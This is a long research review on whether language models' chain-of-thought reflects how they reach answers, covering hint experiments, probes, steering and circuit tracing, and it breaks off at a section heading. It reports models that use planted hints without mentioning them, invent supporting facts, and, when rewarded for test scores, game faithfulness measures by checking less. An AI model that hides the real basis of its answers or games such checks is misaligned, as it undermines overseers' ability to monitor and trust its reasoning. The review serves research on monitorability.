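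A high score on these tests can also come from bad reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reports the effects of rewarding models for high scores during training. When the reward was for doing well on the early-answering test, only 41% of the steps in the CoT were informative, compared with 52% when the reward was for correct answers. When the reward was for changing the answer after an inserted mistake, the share of steps in which the model explored the problem fell from 80% to 31%. The model also corrected itself less, apparently because the easiest way to let a mistake change the answer is to stop checking for mistakes.

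## Planting a hint that the model uses but does not mention

The experiments so far edited the chain of thought (CoT). Another kind edits the prompt instead. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as a line stating that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model picks B only with the hint, the hint probably changed its answer. The experimenter then checks whether the second CoT mentions that the hint influenced the answer.

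The experimenter keeps only the questions where the answer switches to the hinted option and reports how often the CoT mentions the hint. This tests the second sense of "faithful", in which the CoT describes how the model reached its answer. Because the experimenter planted the hint, they know at least one thing that influenced the answer.

Keeping only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer discards most of the data. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many models failed to mention the cue in those cases too. The paper calls this hidden unfaithfulness. That seems harsh, since an explanation doesn't need to mention a cue that didn't change the answer. Some of the switches also happen by chance, because a model that samples its text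 can change its answer at random and occasionally land on the hinted option.

### How often models admit it

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. In others, they suggested an answer. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about soccer, which it is. When the prompt suggested that it was implausible, the model wrote that people don't commonly use that phrase in soccer and did not mention the suggestion. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a critical review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025).

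Those models wrote short explanations. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the same design to models trained to reason at length. They used six hints:

- a user's stated opinion about the answer
- an earlier turn in which the model had apparently already given that answer
- a black square next to the right option in each worked example, and next to the hinted option in the real question
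- metadata listing the answer
- code from a grading program that accepts only that answer
- a note telling the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the answer

A chain of thought counted as acknowledging the hint only if it both mentioned the hint and relied on it. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought met this standard about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

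These percentages depend a lot on the set-up. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. In both studies, reasoning models mentioned the hints more often than older models did, but the figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 points. One likely source of error is the judge, usually another language model, that decides what counts as a mention. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against their own labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

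In a more recent study, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a misleading sentence to thousands of exam-style questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. The models mentioned it in 81–98% of their reasoning traces, and a human annotator almost always agreed with the judge. These rates are much higher than the 25% and 39%, but they aren't comparable because they include traces where the model considered the false claim and rejected it. The hints still work on fairly recent models. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time after the fabricated evidence and 49% after the bare assertion.

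### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Hints like these are artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether models also omit their reasons on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Fifteen models answered each question ten times.

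Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that neither is south of the other in any meaningful sense because they are on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200.

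A model can contradict itself by simple error, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions before they called a pair unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type, such as those asking which of two books is shorter, had to lean at least 5% towards yes or towards no. And the question it got wrong had to be the one where this lean points to the wrong answer. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on, which comes to two pairs. (Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of up to about 20%. They fell when the researchers removed ambiguous questions.)

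The innocent explanation is that changing the order of the names changes which facts the model recalls. If it recalls a different release date for a film in each version of the question, each CoT could faithfully report what it recalled. This explanation is possible for the 52% of unfaithful pairs, for the typical model, in which the facts changed but the style of argument did not. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt it, because the errors tended to appear in just the version where the model needed them to justify its answer. Faulty recall also can't explain another 18% of pairs, in which the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, as in the river example.

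They found a different kind of gap in competition mathematics. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2 that didn't work, and wrote that after careful examination there were no others. The answer is right, but one failed attempt doesn't prove it. The model must have had some other basis for its answer, perhaps how such problems usually turn out. Memorization is probably not the whole explanation, since models made the same kind of leap on an exam released after their training data ended.

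### Around the text or through it

When a hint changes the answer and the CoT doesn't mention it, the hint may seem to have bypassed the CoT. nostalgebraist originally interpreted Turpin and colleagues' results this way in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. On that interpretation, the CoT stays roughly constant while the answer varies with the bias, so the answer can't be a function of the CoT alone.

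A commenter called Reed pointed out that the chains of thought change to fit the bias, as when the model invented a fact about soccer phrases, and that the only constant is that they never mention the bias. nostalgebraist agreed and added a note to the post withdrawing the explanation.

Once the CoT contains the false remark about soccer, the answer "implausible" follows from it, and a model that read only its own text could well give that answer. So these results are compatible with the causal chain from question to CoT to answer, even though the CoT leaves out why the model wrote that remark instead of a true one. The hint may affect the computation that writes the CoT, with the answer then depending on the CoT as usual. Or it may affect the answer directly, with the written argument having no effect. Checking whether the CoT mentions the hint can't distinguish these two possibilities.

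nostalgebraist's reply added that people argue like this all the time. Someone wants a claim to be true, tries out arguments until one seems to work, and then presents that argument without mentioning the wish. The argument may be what convinces the audience, and may even be what convinces the speaker.

A hint can affect the answer directly or through the CoT, and measuring direct and indirect effects separates these two routes. As described earlier, Zaman and Srivastava found that a professor's unmentioned hint affected the answer by both routes, often in similar amounts. They also tested two larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B, pasting the hinted CoT into the plain prompt again made the hinted answer more likely. In Qwen3-32B, pasting CoTs written with the metadata hint into the plain prompt made the hinted answer *less* likely. Those CoTs seem to have contained arguments against the hinted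 option. The two routes can therefore work against each other, and a measurement of their combined effect would hide this.

### Transplanting the hinted reasoning

Macar and colleagues traced, sentence by sentence, how a hint influences the answer through the written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, answered each exam question 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong option and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than ten percentage points. For each, they chose one CoT that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

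For the transplant, they pasted the first sentence of this CoT into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and let the model continue from there 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The model computes its activations afresh from the pasted words, so anything it had worked out from the hint is lost unless it affected the wording. If the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time from the question alone and 30% of the time after eight pasted sentences, those sentences raise the rate by 20 percentage points.

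As Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the CoT, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The rise was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. The model, now without the hint, also didn't immediately reject the pasted reasoning, so the biased reasoning can't have been obviously absurd. They call this *nudged reasoning*. Writing a CoT involves many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to go back and check. A hint might raise the chance that a sentence supports the hinted answer from 5% to 10%. No reader would notice this in a single sentence, but the effect adds up over thirty. The word "Wait", with which these models often begin to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

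Zaman and Srivastava found a pattern inside the models that fits this account. They used the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into the words they most resemble, on CoTs that never contained words like "Stanford" or "professor". Such words still appeared in the translated activations, often near "answer", after words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The argument can change direction at these points. But this is only a correlation and doesn't show that the hint changed what the model wrote there.

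A model can also be nudged without a planted hint. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, and changed only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. The chains of thought in such tests almost never mention gender or ethnicity. The researchers restarted the model from different points in thousands of chains of thought to measure how much each kind of sentence affected the decision. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified, for instance, made rejection much more likely. The name affected how often the model made certain remarks, and these differences helped explain the bias in its decisions.

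The transplant shows that a CoT written with the hint present is enough to shift the answer after the hint is removed. It doesn't measure the hint's direct effect, which is how much the hint would shift the answer without that text. The shape of the curve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Macar and colleagues chose CoTs that ended in the hinted answer. Any CoT that ends in B will push a model towards B by the time it nears its conclusion, whether or not anyone gave a hint, and Garcia's results on wrong last lines suggest that this push can be very strong. The early sentences are better evidence because they come before the model has stated an answer. A fair comparison would transplant CoTs that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

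Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the transplant on medical questions and acknowledge that they lacked this control. Their comparison of two kinds of hint, fabricated evidence and bare assertion, is still informative without it. They used 40 silent CoTs from the same small model, half written after each kind of hint. They truncated each CoT at four-sentence intervals and had the model finish it 30 times from each point.

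| | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Point in the CoT where the hinted answer reaches 50% (median) | 35% of the way through | 72% of the way through |
| Average probability of the hinted answer over the CoT (median) | 0.56 | 0.24 |

All of these CoTs ended in the hinted answer, so ordinary commitment near the end can't easily explain why one group turned towards it so much earlier. A false clinical claim gives the model something to reason with and seems to shape the argument from early on. With a bare assertion, which offers no such content, the model apparently reasons more or less normally for most of the text and moves to the hinted answer towards the end. So "a steady nudge throughout" may not be the right description for bare assertions, at least in medicine. Twenty CoTs of each kind is a small sample from one small model, but the difference was large and statistically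 significant.

### What silence means

Barez and colleagues take the failure to mention hints as evidence against treating CoTs as explanations. They say a faithful CoT must have sound steps that contribute to the answer, and must include all the relevant causes. A CoT that omits a decisive hint fails the last condition. They don't require a record of every internal operation, and they accept that a CoT can be useful without being faithful. But they worry about misplaced trust. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used CoT treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the figure was 38%.

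Barez and colleagues are right on the narrow point, since the suggestion that the soccer explanation left out decided the answer. But they also write that the position bias in Turpin and colleagues' experiments works through attention patterns independent of the verbal reasoning. The hint studies didn't establish that, and the transplants and mediation tests count against it as a general account of hints. At least part of an unmentioned hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. In some individual cases, though, the text looks much more like a cover story, including one in which researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer.

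Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of CoTs' silence about hints to incompleteness. The usual test classed at least 80% of the CoTs in their main experiment as unfaithful. In another test of the same CoTs, they left the hint in the prompt but replaced the whole CoT with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model given the black-squares hint. In those cases, the model couldn't reach the hinted answer from the hint alone, or couldn't do so reliably.

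Another test edits the model's weights until it has unlearned a particular step, then asks for the answer with no CoT. If the answer changes, the step corresponded to something the model was using even when it wrote no CoT. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the CoTs that could be tested this way contained such a step. Gemma-3-4B did worse on this test but better on the test with the dots, so the two tests don't measure the same property.

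They also reasoned that if omission is a matter of space, a model should mention the hint sooner or later when it gets more attempts. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in n of its samples and mentions the hint in c of those. Their measure is the chance that at least one of k samples drawn from the n mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They drew 128 samples per question and averaged the result over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B got close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, the scores of all three models barely changed as k increased. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with k on all three hints.

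Zaman and Srivastava say that a steady rise in faithful@k suggests incompleteness, while a flat curve suggests something closer to real unfaithfulness. A statistician would naturally object that the measure can't support this distinction, because faithful@k rises with k whenever c is above zero. A model that mentions the hint in 10 of 100 samples, purely at random, scores 0.10 at k = 1 and 0.84 at k = 16. One that almost never mentions it has a flat curve. The different curves may therefore reflect only different rates of mention. The paper discusses the objection that the measure picks out lucky runs, and answers it partly with the mediation results. Those results are better evidence because they show the unmentioned hint affecting the answer through the text, and they don't depend on what the model might have written on another attempt.

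It's also not obvious why a model would mention a hint. If it can use "the answer is B" within one forward pass, writing the hint down doesn't help it answer.

### Hints that take work to use

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) starts from this last point. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked what happens when the model can't use the hint without reasoning about it.

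Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B math problems with whole-number answers, so that lucky guesses were very unlikely. They kept only problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried. If it then got one right with a clue in the prompt, it had presumably used the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another was an email exchange with a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer was the puzzle's solution plus 4.

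To measure how hard a clue was, they gave the model the clue by itself, in 100 variations, and asked it to solve the clue without a CoT. If the model put at least 99% probability on the right solution, they called the clue trivial. If it put 1% or less on that solution, they said the clue required a CoT. The three clues they had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

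They also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the CoT to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one only requires it to show every major step of working the clue out. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model might claim to have dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. Its CoT fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the calculation, but passes the relaxed one because it shows the steps.

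The models weren't reliably faithful by the strict standard, even on complex clues, but they nearly always were by the relaxed one. Among 21,272 CoTs for clues that required a CoT, METR found three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors. Even when the clue was trivial, the CoT usually revealed that the model had used it. Another model, which saw the problem and the CoT but not the clue, detected about 99% of the cases where a clue had been used and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions.

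Part of this result follows from the design. If a model can't decode a clue without writing, and it gets the answer from the clue anyway, then it must have done some of the decoding in its text. METR notes that nothing guaranteed this text would be readable, so the real finding is that the models wrote out the steps in plain language rather than in a code or odd wording.

However, the prompts were rather unnatural. Without special prompting, the models often ignored the clues and kept trying to solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more than 85% of the time for many clues. METR therefore wrote a prompt to make the models use the clues, which may also have made them more likely to mention the clues. Attempts to prompt the models into hiding their reasoning didn't change the overall result much.

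## Reading the answer from a model's activations before the reasoning is finished

METR's models had to work out the harder clues in writing. On an easier question, the answer may already be in the activations before the model writes anything, as it must be if the reasoning is post hoc. In the experiments so far, researchers could only infer this from how edits and hints changed the model's answers. They can also look for the answer directly with a tool called a probe.

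### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on many questions, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each record with the answer the model went on to give. The simplest kind compares averages. If μ_yes is the average activation on questions the model ends up answering "yes", and μ_no is the same for "no", then the probe is the difference:

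w = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question, the researchers check how closely the activations point in the direction of w. The closer the match, the more likely the model is to answer "yes".

If the probe predicts well on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using it. In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could read a property very accurately even when the model's task didn't require it. A probe can also learn the labels itself. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers give each word a consistent but meaningless label. Probes often do well on these tasks too, because the activations identify the word and the probe can memorize each word's label, so a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline.

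### Answers that are readable before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes to activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, on four sets of questions with two possible answers. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

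| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | AUC of the probe before the CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms (does a historical statement contain one?) | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social Chemistry (is this behaviour acceptable?) | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports Understanding (is this sentence plausible?) | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical Deduction (does the conclusion follow?) | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

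The answer was easiest to read in advance on tasks where the CoT helped least. The probe's AUC was lowest on Logical Deduction in all five models, and below 0.8 in four of them. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe's direction into words, they mostly got general concepts, such as "impossible" for Anachronisms. So the probe seems to detect a judgement about the question rather than a stored choice between A and B.

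Cox and colleagues call this a "pre-committed" answer, which is a bit strong, because the models often abandoned it when the CoT contradicted it. When they replaced the CoT with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, so the models could usually give the same answer without it. But when they replaced it with a misleading CoT, every model changed more than half of its answers on Anachronisms, the task where the probe was almost perfect.

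### Steering the answer

A probe can only find a correlation. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations and see what happens, which is called steering. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations x at every token after the prompt:

x′ = x + αw

The question and the network stay the same, so if answers change more often than chance sampling explains, the added vector caused the change. Any large disturbance might do that, so the researchers also steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction, w. These flipped up to about half of the answers, as would happen if the model were guessing between two options. Steering along w flipped more answers in every pairing, and the gap was widest in the two largest models.

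Steering the model also changed its argument. On a question about Lionel Messi, the model normally started from a true fact and answered correctly. When Cox and colleagues steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer that followed from that claim. They call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model stated only true facts but gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

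The invented facts are evidence that steering did more than damage the model's reasoning, because random damage would rarely produce exactly the false fact needed to support the new answer. They also show that the steered representation influences what the model writes. The model may still have relied on the text for its answer, which follows from the false claim about Messi, much as the answer in Turpin and colleagues' experiment followed from a false remark about soccer. Steering may even have changed what the model recalled about Messi, in which case the CoT accurately reported a corrupted memory.

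Non-entailment is better evidence for a direct route, because the answer changed without support from the text. But Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the answer, so they may only have pushed the model towards a different last word. They suggest switching off the steering before the model answers.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tried this in a different setting, steering small reasoning models towards emotions such as fear while they made risky choices. In several tasks, steering only the thinking had broadly the same effect as steering everything, so much of the influence probably passed through the thinking. The result is preliminary and may not hold for factual questions.

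In the Messi example α was 8, so the researchers added eight times the average difference between "yes" and "no" questions at every token. This shows that the direction can change the answer, but not how much it affects the answer at its natural strength. *Amnesic Probing* instead removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes, which tests whether the model needs it.

Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports more success steering Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on a different kind of decision: whether to call an external tool, such as a function that sets the volume. On two sets of requests, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. The AUC dipped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end, and the probe's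 early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was the volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

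Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned in writing. In one comparison, steering flipped 62% of its decisions with thinking turned on and 29% with it turned off. This is consistent with some of the effect building up through the text, but steering also acts on many more tokens when thinking is on.

### Sums worked out along the way

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found almost the reverse in arithmetic. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the value of every variable was a single digit. The model copied the equations, wrote that B = 5, substituted it to get A = 1 + 5, and answered 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the first set. The table gives the best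 accuracy of any probe for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Problem | Variable | Steps needed | Before the CoT | During the CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Before the chain of thought began, the probes sometimes found values that took one step to compute, but rarely those that took two or three. On the middle problem, the probes' accuracy for A at that stage was no higher than 26% in any of the nine models tested.

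Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find out which activations the model relied on. They ran the model on one problem, saved its activations, and pasted some of them into a run on another problem with different numbers. If the output then changed to the first problem's answer, the pasted activations must have contained that answer or something that determines it. Patching activations from the CoT often changed the output this way, while patching those from the problem statement had little effect. The final answer depended mostly on the latest equations, which had just stated the values the model needed.

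Information can be present in a model's activations but largely unused, as it was for B. The probe could read B about half the time from the model's first pass over "B = 2 + 3", but when the researchers patched that equation in the problem statement, the value of B that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in its CoT almost never changed. Patching had a weak effect in some other model families.

These patches can't show that the first reading of the problem was irrelevant. The CoT begins by copying the equations, so patching the originals leaves a second copy intact. Kudo and colleagues also held the words of the CoT fixed while they patched, so the first reading could still have determined what the model wrote, a question they say is outside the scope of their study. The same limitation applies to Fu and colleagues' edits to DeepSeek-R1's thinking. When Kudo and colleagues call the CoT faithful, they mostly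 mean that the answer depends on it.

They don't see a real contradiction with Cox's results. A model can judge a sentence about sports from memory, but it has to work out a chain of sums. Cox's probes did worst on Logical Deduction, which also takes several steps.

### The commitment boundary

Many answers become fixed somewhere in the middle of the CoT. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for that point with its sentence-by-sentence version of early answering. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in the answer it gives after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence where confidence rises most:

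i* = the i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The tests covered three reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The problems came from MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

Confidence usually jumped instead of climbing steadily. In gpt-oss-20b's CoTs for MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its CoT, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Confidence then stayed high until the end, even though many later sentences hedged or rechecked the result. The paper calls these later steps *epiphenomenal*, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

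The researchers also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's CoTs for AIME. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61%. With 50% of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text therefore has some effect on the answer, since altering half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model with altered later text could still read the intact earlier part, while a model with altered earlier text had no unaltered copy to use.

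If the later steps do little, the model could stop early. The researchers trained probes on MATH-500 to tell from the activations whether the model had no guess yet, a temporary guess or its final one, and ended the reasoning after two "final" readings in a row. This shortened CoTs by 6% to 55%, depending on the setting. The cut was 55% for Gemma 4 on MATH-500, among other settings, though the probe failed to detect that the model had settled on its final answer in a quarter of the CoTs there. With gpt-oss-20b, the cut was 35% on GPQA-Diamond and 25% on AIME. On ZebraLogic it was only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

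An answer that becomes fixed partway through the CoT may depend on the steps written before that boundary, so the boundary alone isn't evidence of post-hoc reasoning. In the 347 × 28 example, the sum is settled once the model has written 6940 and 2776. If the model then spent another page checking the sum without changing it, most of the CoT would be epiphenomenal by this measure, even though the answer may depend entirely on those two numbers.

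This interpretation is more likely because the paper kept only questions for which the model needed its CoT. Its results therefore show how long models keep writing after they have an answer, but not how often they have one before they start.

The boundary could also just be the sentence where the model writes the answer. If so, the model might later copy the answer from that sentence, as Garcia's models did with the last line of a worked solution.

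### Early answers in eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, kept track of whether the answer was already on the page. They also cut CoTs short, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared translated school math problems with translated AIME problems, in 11 languages. Let a(r) be the share of problems the model solves, within a set number of tries, when it sees a fraction r of its CoT. Let g(r) be the share of those in which the visible text already contains the right answer. Their latent reasoning score is

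LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

A high score means the model can often answer correctly before it has written the answer. On the school problems, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On AIME, it scored 0.06 in English and 0.00 in the other two languages.

A model that can't solve AIME problems will score near zero anyway. Nemotron-32B, which was trained differently, is more informative because it solved many of them. Its accuracy in English, averaged over all the cut-off points, was 0.43, but its latent reasoning score was 0.02. It could rarely give the right answer to a competition problem before the answer appeared in its text. It also scored 0.11 on the school problems in English, because it often wrote the answer within the first fifth of its CoT and kept writing. A test based only on whether the answer stopped changing would have shown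 early commitment here too, even though the model had already written those answers down.

Memory explains some of the early answers, but probably not most of them. Liu and colleagues took English school problems that the 32-billion-parameter model had solved without a CoT, changed one number in each, and tested the model again without a CoT. It still gave the old answer in 32% of cases, although about a tenth of such edits hadn't changed the right answer. When they reworded the problems instead, the model solved 81% of them.

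The "latent reasoning" score overstates how much a model reasons without writing, because it also counts answers that rely on written steps. For example, a model gets credit for latent reasoning when it has written both partial products and only needs to add them. Accuracy with no CoT is a cleaner measure, and on the school problems it was around 20% on the first try in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

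### Difficulty and the moment of measurement

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of difficulty by giving DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B easy questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and hard ones from GPQA-Diamond. Ordinary probes on single tokens failed, so they trained probes that combine activations from the whole CoT so far. They also asked another language model to read the same text and identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

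On MMLU, the probe could predict the final answer long before the reader could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 CoTs, it was at least 90% confident in the answer throughout. One of these CoTs answered a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the reader both began near chance and improved at similar rates. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. The probe also tended to predict larger models' answers earlier on MMLU, probably because those models know more of the answers outright.

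*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that where the boundary falls depends more on the model family than on difficulty. This conflicts less with the findings of Boppana and colleagues than it seems to, because the paper's choice of questions excluded the easy cases in which they found the largest effect.

Even for similar decisions, probes can differ in how early they can read the decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model deciding whether to act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the CoT, the probe's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the 0.631 of a predictor that saw only the text, but it reached 0.976 at the end. Esakkiraja's probes could read a decision about tools before any reasoning. One possible reason for the difference is that a prompt listing the available tools often makes the right decision obvious. *Why2Speak* also points out that a late probe may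 just be reading what is already written in the CoT.

A probe can also detect what the model is *about* to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They placed probes just before the model named a candidate that it would later reject. The probes identified that candidate 97% of the time but the model's final answer only 22% of the time, when guessing would give 19%. Probe accuracy for the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and 86% one token before. Kudo's probes also improved a few tokens before each value appeared, so that improvement may partly reflect what the model was about to write. Kudo's main finding is less affected because it rests on the probes' low accuracy before the CoT.

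But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was easier to read from the activations than the next option the model would mention. Even before any option had appeared in the CoT, the probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 40 percentage points. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, and an attempt to separate the effects of these differences failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

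## Tracing the circuits behind three of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations

A probe can find an answer in a model's activations, but it doesn't show how the model computed that answer or how it uses the answer afterwards. Circuit tracing tries to identify those steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Three of the paper's examples compare the model's written CoT with the computation that produced one digit in it.

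### How an attribution graph works

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the components of Haiku that process each position separately. It has 30 million units, called features, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one might be labeled "Texas" and another "say a capital". Replacing the original components with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* that is easier to interpret.

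*Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), explains how to get from there to a graph for one prompt. The researchers run the original model and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference. The replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Because the method guarantees this match, it isn't evidence that the two models reach their output in the same way.

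The active features become the nodes of the graph, together with the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. If "Texas" had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it would contribute 1.5 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and arrows. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand.

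The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", then from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin", as well as a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had used the state as an intermediate step within one forward pass, without writing anything down.

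### Three ways to arrive at an 8

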